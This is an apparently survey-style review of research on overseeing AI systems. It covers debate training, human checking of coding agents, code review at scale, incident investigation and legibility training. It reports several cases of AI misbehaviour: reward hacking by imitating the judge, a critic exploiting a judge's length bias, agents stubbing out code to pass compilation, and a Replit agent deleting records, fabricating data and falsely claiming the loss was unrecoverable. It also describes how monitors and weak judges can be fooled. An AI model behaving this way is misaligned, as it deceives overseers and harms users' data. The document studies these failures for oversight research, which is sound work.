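A judge that does well in a single test may do badly once a model has trained against it for a long time and learned its weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on scores from another AI. Reward hacking means earning high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

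The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable verdicts was the reward. The judge stayed fixed throughout. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

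Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. The model learned to write text made to look as if it came from the judge or the critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this in about 90 per cent of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, and the judge remained about as good at recognising correct solutions. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more, because developers who don't know the true answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

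Debate worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic's statements grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe long criticisms. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, and accuracy was similar across the three. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. The researchers told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely confirmed them, because agreeing earned it less reward.

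The length limit would become a bigger problem as the work gets more complex. A critic can point out a wrong multiplication in 50 words, but it may need several pages to explain why an assumption early in a long argument makes a later step invalid. Giving a judge that much text is unsafe if several pages of nonsense can sway it. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. An AI can therefore recognize a wrong answer and still be unable to convince a weaker judge that it is wrong.

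The researchers also tested an even weaker judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The model being trained exploited this judge sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further, enough that accuracy nearly matched that of debate under the normal judge. However, the arguments got worse. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver replied with accusations in capital letters.

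In one failed variant, which is closer to splitting a task, the researchers had the solver write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check small pieces in order. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training without a critic and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that keeping to the format distracted the solver from the mathematics. This is only weak evidence against splitting, because there was no critic to point out a bad step and the judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution.

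### A gradual decline or a sudden failure

In the games, the overseer's chances of success fell gradually as the gap in ability widened, except where one side's skill had levelled off. But the Elo formula is a smooth curve, so fitting it to the results would tend to hide a sudden drop. In the training experiments, the judge also gradually became less reliable, and weaker judges did so faster.

The results of Elasky and colleagues' experiment look more like a threshold, since debate either helped a lot or, for two pairs, did not help. The threshold did not depend on the size of the gap between the models. The two Gemini models had the widest gap, and debate helped by 14 points. Two of the programming pairs had almost the same gap, about 8.5 points, but debate helped only one of them. This does not contradict Engels and colleagues, who measured how often the overseer succeeds, because a judge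 can gain a great deal from a critic and still be wrong too often to rely on.

Oversight came closest to collapsing when the critic could write as much as it liked and won almost every case. A bias in the judge caused this, and the problems were no harder than before. None of the five studies made the work steadily longer or more intricate while keeping the judge and the debaters the same. They can therefore show that oversight gets worse as the AI gets better, but not how complex a task can become before a given judge can no longer follow it.

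### No splitting and no long arguments

None of the five studies tested splitting a task recursively into subtasks. In every debate, the judge read the whole exchange and ruled on the whole answer. The debaters did not have to narrow their dispute to a single subclaim, and the judges did not have to combine answers to several parts. The nested oversight in the games splits the capability gap between the models into smaller steps but does not split the task.

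The debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment were also short, at most 600 words each, and the researchers call their questions "structurally simple". Obfuscated arguments hide an error among many steps, and a debate this short has little room for those steps.

Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol, because the theory assumes a different structure of argument and particular differences in computing power. This describes the theorems fairly, but people encountered obfuscated arguments in ordinary debates before anyone had proved theorems about them. More likely, the problem had no occasion to appear in these studies. In four of them, the researchers only gave the models instructions and did not train them to win. In the fifth, training did reward winning, but the models found easier tricks, such as posing as the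 judge, and so did not need to learn how to spread an error over many plausible steps.

Irving made a similar complaint in the 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, before three of these studies appeared. He said that the experiments since the original physics debates had been underpowered in various ways and could not detect obfuscated arguments, so too little experimental work had gone into the problem. Barnes wanted future experiments to use well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted them to test whether the judge gets the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats another method by a statistically significant margin.

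Her two requests go together, because a team that expects its judges to be right almost every time can run far fewer debates and give each one more time. To detect a difference between 60 and 70 per cent accuracy, researchers need about 350 sessions with each method, which forces them to keep every session short and cheap. By contrast, judges who were right only 90 per cent of the time would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting 29 debates in a row right. A run of 29 correct verdicts would therefore be good evidence that their accuracy is above 90 per cent, and 29 debates is few enough to give each one several days.

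## People checking the work of AI agents

The judges in these experiments listened to an AI argue for an answer and then gave a verdict. In the workplace, a person more often receives finished work from an AI agent. No opponent points out the weak spot, so the person has to decide what to check.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to check a coding agent's work. Each person worked through six short tasks. In each task the agent wrote a single function, which is about as small as a subtask can be. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code also had to pass a set of automatic checks, and the researchers warned participants that these covered only basic functionality.

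In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, the code had a *silent defect*, meaning it was wrong but still passed the checks. People readily noticed the visible failures. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, they fixed 28, or 39 per cent.

### What people checked

In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a member owed from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

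In 65 of the 71 cases where people missed a defect, they had done more than run the compulsory checks. In 23 of those, the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In 40 cases, people tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. In five cases, the person looked at that evidence but did not realise what it meant. In another four, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

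About two thirds of the failures (29 of 43) happened before anyone had tested a particular requirement. Small parts are easier to read, but a person still has to think of the question that would expose the error. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the function ignored capital letters, which the task required. The code failed when the participant tested this.

### Feeling careful and being careful

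Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect.

People's confidence was only weakly related to how effective their oversight was. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a silent defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. The researchers then showed them their results, but the averages in the second round were similar, at 4.22 and 3.94. This is probably because people based their confidence on signs that look the same whether or not the code has a silent defect. For example,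 one participant assumed the solution was correct because the test cases and the automatic checks had both passed.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. People also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the defect. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two groups of tasks.

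More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share of defects fixed also rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. In the second round, people chose better tests and understood the results better, but they did not check more often. Seeing their earlier failures may have helped, and so may practice.

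Wariness may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, compared with one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

The 39 per cent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. The tasks also had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. However, everyone could read the whole function in a few minutes, which is rarely possible with an agent's work in a large program.

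### Reviewing code in a company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end of the study period, it was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

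The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The company coped mainly by handing the work to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| a review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
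| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose much faster than their share of the total, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. About 11 of the 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310.

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, so these figures don't prove carelessness. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging. People seem to have put at least as much effort into the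 AI's code when they reviewed it, but they could not keep up with the volume.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For "fleet operators", people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so part of the difference comes from the people themselves.

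*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Developers who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. If reviewers gave the most attention to the people who knew the code least, those developers' changes would probably have received more scrutiny and taken longer to approve.

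### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. He et al. found that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, whereas they should have become more common if poor review had let many more bad changes through. The share of pull requests the company merged fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 per cent. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in the quality of the code.

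That is a reasonable conclusion, but we can learn little from it about the quality of the review. Reverts would also have stayed flat if reviewers had approved everything without reading it and the agents' code had happened to be good, or if the AI reviewers had caught the same mistakes that people used to catch.

A revert also requires someone to notice the problem and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. A billing program that ignores refunds might run for months before a customer complains, and by then an engineer would probably correct it with a new change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the company, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored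 change, which is some evidence against a wave of new defects. However, they could match changes only by repository, not by file.

Some problems would not show up in reverts. Code can work today and still be hard to change next year. Engineers also learn about code they did not write by reviewing it, and if none of them has read a component, they are not well placed to judge the next change to it.

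### Merging a million lines

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes what can take the place of reading the code that AI agents write. Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the translation added just over a million. The work took 11 days in May 2026, from start to merge. At 500 lines an hour, one person would have needed about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read the new code once. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it and makes the model he used, so he had an interest in the project's success.

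Sumner's main safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the old and new versions. He merged the translation only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running.

He also divided the work among agents, with about 64 running at the peak. For each piece, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning. Another agent then made the corrections. The reviewers caught errors that compiled and looked plausible, such as one that would have made the program free the same memory twice.

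When Sumner saw a recurring mistake, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. At one stage, he asked them to get every component to compile, and they began replacing difficult functions with empty ones and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. He also read a lot of the code, comparing the old and new versions side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies.

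By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. The test suite had passed before the merge, so it had presumably missed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list sat inside a check called an assertion. Zig ran that line in every version of the program, but Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the update never happened there. A person comparing the two files could easily see matching lines and miss the difference. The two reviewing agents were copies of one model, so they might well both miss the same faults.

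Nineteen known faults in a million lines is a small number, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. But the count covers less than two months and includes only the faults that somebody found. Translation is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program defines what the new one should do. An agent writing a new program has no original to match, so somebody must first work out what the tests should check. The people in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often failed to work this out for a single function.

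### Reading the record afterwards

When something goes wrong, investigators may have to use AI agents' records to work out what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to do this after a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attempt, for which two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

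The record contained more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. The investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Spending one minute on each message or file would take over 1,160 hours, not counting the transcripts. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours. The record was also incomplete, because OpenAI's datasets did not capture a small part of the relevant activity.

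The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits. Those agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. Splitting up the reading had produced more analysis than three people could check thoroughly.

The investigators did find some errors in the agents' work. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model they used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of whichever agent's transcript it was reading. METR saw no case of it lying but was not confident of being able to detect one.

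METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

Companies that use agents every day face a smaller version of this problem. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and check their credit histories. Recording every step would be impractically expensive, and the data is spread across several companies' systems. Software can flag suspicious cases, but a person with banking expertise must still decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against a client. Computer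 security teams already receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71 per cent among security-centre staff.

### Approving steps and approving outcomes

A person can also supervise an agent while it works by approving its actions one at a time. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that this puts the approval at the wrong level. People ask for a task in ordinary language, and the software grants or refuses permission for single operations, but the harm lies in the outcome. Huang imagines a log that lists 47 approvals but doesn't show where they were leading.

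Suppose an agent asks to copy some customer records to a test server so that it can reproduce a fault. The engineer checking its work approves, because engineers often copy records for this purpose. Two hours and 60 requests later, the agent asks to give an outside contractor access to the test server. This request also seems reasonable and doesn't mention the earlier one, so the engineer approves it too. The contractor can now read the customer records, which the engineer never meant to allow.

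People who approve an agent's work one step at a time assume that the outcome is acceptable if every step is. But they can judge each step correctly and still miss a danger that comes from combining the steps, as in OpenAI's example of the servers and routers.

Huang's main real example, taken from a report in *Fortune*, is an investor who spent days building a product with Replit's coding agent. The investor had set limits and written the most important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of business executives and made up about 4,000 user records. It then told him, falsely, that the lost data could not be recovered. He had authorised the agent to build a product around a database, and no single operation triggered a stop.

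The case shows that permission to work on a task can lead to an outcome the user had tried to rule out. It is weaker evidence that harmless steps can add up to harm, because deleting the records was harmful by itself. A rule requiring confirmation before any deletion might have prevented this. In the test server example, a confirmation rule would help only if somebody had thought of that combination of steps beforehand.

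### How overseeing can wear down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Part of the effect happens within a day. Agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is called *approval fatigue*. The habit is understandable if dangerous requests are rare. If a person gets 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one arrives about once a week, and approving everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

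The person checking an agent's work is often also its user, who wants the job finished. For each request, they are supposed to remember the agent's plan, understand what it has done so far and foresee what might go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues say that current software isn't designed to support this much mental work. It shows what the agent is doing, quickly and at length, instead of what a person needs to know to judge it.

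People can also gradually lose the skills they need to check an agent's work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". An automatic system leaves the operator to handle rare emergencies, but it takes over the routine work that keeps the operator skilled enough to handle them. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen with AI agents. New workers may be affected most, because they might never acquire those skills.

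Research on automation has found that people become less vigilant and tend to accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong. In one study, experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers have also written that watching over an agent is dull. Another study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

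This evidence supports the short-term claim better than the long-term one. The developers' shortcuts resemble the generic checks in *Looks Fine to Me*, and both studies observed what people did while using agents, but neither followed them over time to see whether they got worse at checking. Brain connectivity during essay writing is also very different from the ability to review an agent's work, and Mitchell and colleagues call that finding initial evidence. The study by He and colleagues did follow the same company for over two years, but it measured how much people reviewed, not how well.

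Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. If tired people approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training may produce more of them without anyone intending it, making careful checking even less likely. This is a plausible extension of what happens when a model is trained to satisfy a weak judge, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

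The best reply to their argument is that people adapt. Users learned when to trust search engines and automatic text completion, and they may learn the same about agents. *Looks Fine to Me* provides some support for this, since its participants fixed nearly twice as many silent defects after seeing the results of their first three tasks. Checking less can also be sensible. Several people interviewed for that study said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake. Nobody could benefit from using agents while checking everything.

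Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is working. They add that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. Adaptation also depends on feedback. The participants in the experiment learned within the hour which of their solutions had failed, but an engineer who approves a change with a hidden defect may not hear about it for months, if ever, and until then the approval seems correct.

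Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep people practised and alert. An organisation can have its experts regularly do their work without AI, split long periods of supervision into shifts, and make sure that whoever approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it. It can also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches, which measures how effective oversight is directly instead of relying on confidence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge its staff. There is also some evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

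## Ways of making AI work easier to check

Developers can make AI work easier to follow by changing what the overseer has to look at. They can train an AI to write solutions that a weaker judge can follow, have it write proofs that a program checks, or condense a large body of work into something a person has time to read. Shifts and planted errors may keep an overseer alert, but they don't make the work easier to follow.

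### Training an AI to write for a weaker checker

Training an AI only to get the right answers can make its work unreadable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each question in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

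Their remedy is a *prover-verifier game* between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round of training has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns rewards for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

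The sneaky solutions expose the verifier's weaknesses, and the next round's verifier trains on those solutions. The helpful prover must then produce solutions that are accepted by a verifier trained on many tricks.

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. People took no part in the training, yet they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although Kirchner and colleagues describe that test as a pilot study with design flaws.

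Training worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the two models were the same size, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were also hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. The result suggests that a checker can be too weak for this method, but nobody knows how these ratios correspond to the gap in ability between an AI and a person.

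The sneaky solutions came to resemble small obfuscated arguments. Judging by GPT-4's scores for short portions of them, the average portion became sounder over the rounds while the worst portion stayed bad. GPT-4 could still find the flaw in a short solution to a school problem, but a longer piece of work would have more places to hide one.

### The cost in accuracy

The *legibility tax* is Kirchner and colleagues' term for the accuracy a model gives up to stay readable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that a model solved about 60 per cent of the problems after the prover-verifier game, compared with 80 per cent for one trained only to be correct.

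Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the job between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. When the answer is wrong, training penalises the translator for making the solution highly convincing. The solver was right on 57.0 per cent of the test questions and the translations on 56.9 per cent. A model trained with a version of the ordinary game was right on 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

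The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. They also used small, old models, including a version of Llama 2 from 2023. Their result shows that a model can rewrite solutions without losing accuracy, but not that people can then catch the mistakes.

A translation also does not have to show how the solver reached its answer. This could matter when the answer is a decision, though it hardly matters for arithmetic. If an AI recommended a supplier for a hidden reason, a translator could write a sound case for that supplier without mentioning the reason, and a person who checked every sentence would learn nothing about it.

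Both experiments used problems with known answers, so the researchers knew which solutions to reward. Developers have no such answers for work that nobody can judge. The people in Kirchner and colleagues' tests could probably have solved the problems themselves with more time, so the results are mainly about saving an overseer's time.

### Rewarding sound steps

A model can get the right answer by bad reasoning. Suppose it has to work out 7 + 5 − 3. It adds 7 and 5 to get 13, then subtracts 3 from 13 and gets 9. Both steps are wrong, but the answer is right because the errors cancel out. Rewarding the final answer would reinforce both mistakes.

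*Process supervision* rewards a model for each sound step in a solution. In its basic form, people mark the steps of many solutions, and a second model learns from these marks to score the steps of new ones. Each step is treated as one of the smallest subtasks, so the person marking it must judge whether it follows from the earlier steps but does not need to be able to solve the whole problem.

If people mark each step instead of each solution, a thousand 20-step solutions require 20,000 marks instead of 1,000. Kirchner and colleagues call it expensive to train models on people's step-by-step marks, as earlier work did. Their own method needs only the final answers.

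According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), developers now train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and the main aim is a correct final answer. These models write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Rewarding correct answers takes less work than marking steps, and it allows a model to find methods that a human marker might not recognise as sound.

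Process supervision would also have trouble with long arguments. If 999 of 1,000 steps are sound, the average score is 99.9 per cent, even though the conclusion may be false. Scoring a solution by its worst step avoids this, but only if the marker can recognise the false step. A missing step is even harder to catch, because there is nothing to mark. Roytburg and colleagues point out that a trace can be coherent at every step and still skip reasoning that only a strong model could fill in.

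### Letting a program check the proof

When a mathematical theorem and its proof are written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step. It accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. A longer proof takes the computer more work to check without adding work for the person. Machine checking therefore suits long proofs, for which random checks work poorly.

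People still have to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 2 − 3 is 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction can look like a familiar result but mean something different. An author may also make assumptions that contradict each other. Any conclusion then follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof.

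On a public leaderboard for AI-written proofs on Lean's website, reviewers examine each new problem statement before accepting it, and software checks the solutions automatically. The problems are supposed to rely mostly on definitions from Lean's shared library, with perhaps a page of additional ones. For such a problem, a person has about a page to understand, however long the proof is.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) that they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems and form 372 groups of related results. A group may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so OpenAI is not claiming to have solved 722 separate problems. On average, each result took as much computation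 as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed 20 hours to review each manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take 14,440 hours, or about seven working years.

Lean could check only part of this collection. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), from the science news site Techno-Science, reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version. OpenAI cautioned that some results without a formal version might contain errors. On 7 October, it withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others to correct arguments, repair proofs or clarify conditions. These 17 manuscripts are about 2.4 per cent of the total, but the public had had only one day to read the collection, so this figure is weak evidence of how many errors remain.

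For the results without a formal version, people have to read the proofs. In February, OpenAI had given a model ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

A correct proof can also have faults that Lean does not detect, because Lean checks whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, not whether its ideas are new. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them.

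People can also accept a proof without understanding it. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to publish the results. Exame reports that the group did not vouch for the proofs and that it believes people still need to understand machine-made arguments, verify them together and take responsibility for what they publish. Mathematicians need this understanding to use a proof's idea elsewhere, though an overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can do without much of it.

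Most work has no such checker because nobody can define success precisely enough. Even a simple definition can leave out a requirement. Suppose a programmer asks for proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this definition, because the programmer forgot to require that the list keep all its items. Similarly, if the specification for a billing program omits refunds, a proof could show that code that ignores refunds meets the specification.

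Formal proof can't fully check some tasks, even if nobody forgets a condition. No formal definition can settle the value judgements in choosing a transit system. An engineer can prove that a bridge design will hold under certain assumptions about the steel, but somebody still has to check whether the steel meets them. A safety assessment would need a formal definition of a hidden objective and a reliable way to connect that definition to the billions of numbers inside a model. Formal proof can check some of the smallest subtasks in these tasks, but a person has to judge the rest.

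### Replacing many papers with a few

When no program can check the work, an AI might still reduce how much people have to read. Bowkis and colleagues propose a method called *compactification* for research into the safety of the next AI. An agent would periodically carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a much larger body of research. Human reviewers would read these studies instead of the full body of research.

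In the proposal, a separate agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The new studies get a higher score when its predictions are better, and developers could train the first agent to raise this score.

Nobody has tested this, and the score has some weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 papers look for signs that a new AI is pursuing a hidden objective, and one of them finds some. An agent that always predicts "no signs" is right 99.9 per cent of the time but misses the most important result. Developers could give more weight to surprising findings, but they would have to decide what counts as surprising.

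The score also measures agreement with the original papers, not whether those papers are right. If all 1,000 rest on a false assumption, the new studies could score perfectly by helping the second agent predict the papers' wrong conclusions. Training could also make the new studies harder for people to read, because the second agent might do best with dense tables that no reviewer could follow. Testing human readers as well as the agent would reveal this, but it would take more human time.

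Bowkis and colleagues separately suggest a contest in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another uses an agent to try to find them. The same collection could test compactification. If reviewers who read the new studies found fewer of the planted errors than reviewers who spent the same time on a sample of the original papers, condensing the work would have made its errors harder to find.

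### Summaries from a coordinating agent

Other tools condense work while it is in progress. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system in which one coordinating agent directs several others and summarises their work for the user. For example, if a user asks for a trip to San Francisco, the coordinating agent divides the request into a flight, a hotel and an itinerary, and the user can correct these goals before the agents act on them.

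Zhou separates goals from tasks. A confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400 is a goal, while searching for flights and applying a coupon are tasks. By default, the screen shows whether the agents have met the main goals and hides the steps they took. If the flight lands too late for an evening show, the system marks the conflict, suggests repairs and pauses only the affected part of the plan. The user then chooses a repair or asks for another plan.

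This makes the summary partly checkable. The system gives each goal conditions that a program can test, such as the price limit, and a component called the verifier tests them. Some conditions are hard requirements and others are soft preferences. The verifier reports whether the agents have achieved the goal and also gives a score:

S = (share of hard conditions met) + λ × (share of soft conditions met),

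where λ sets the weight of the preferences. The score alone could mislead. If λ is 0.5, a plan that meets three of four hard conditions and every preference scores 1.25, while a plan that meets all four hard conditions and no preferences scores 1. A user who looked only at the score would choose the plan that breaks a requirement, so the separate report on whether the agents achieved the goal is essential.

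The verifier cannot test everything in the summary. When the evidence is ordinary text or an image, a language model first turns it into data that the rules can handle. If that model misreads a hotel's cancellation policy, the program applies its rules correctly to wrong information. The coordinating agent also draws up the goals, so the user has to notice if one is missing.

Hiding the details saves effort but relies on errors showing in the result. Zhou notes that users tend to inspect the process only when the result seems wrong. The people who missed silent defects in a coding agent's work mostly felt confident, so they would have had little reason to open the hidden panels. Zhou left user studies for later, and it is not known whether this interface helps people find more errors or only makes supervision more comfortable.

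Somebody therefore has to check the summary. If every statement links to the record it is based on, a person can check some of the links at random. This can expose false statements but not omissions. To find those, the person has to choose entries from the record and check whether the summary covers anything important in them. Even then, a random sample will probably miss a single crucial entry among thousands.

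The system must also decide when to interrupt the person. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that a good rule has to weigh the delay and distraction of an interruption against the risk of letting the agent continue, and that the agent itself may need to make this decision. But an agent that has misunderstood a task may not recognise that it needs help, so the person needs another way to notice the misunderstanding.

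### Reading the model's own reasoning

An overseer who reads a model's reasoning trace may find a mistake or a bad intention that isn't visible in the finished work. How useful the trace is depends on whether the model writes down enough for a less capable reader to follow.

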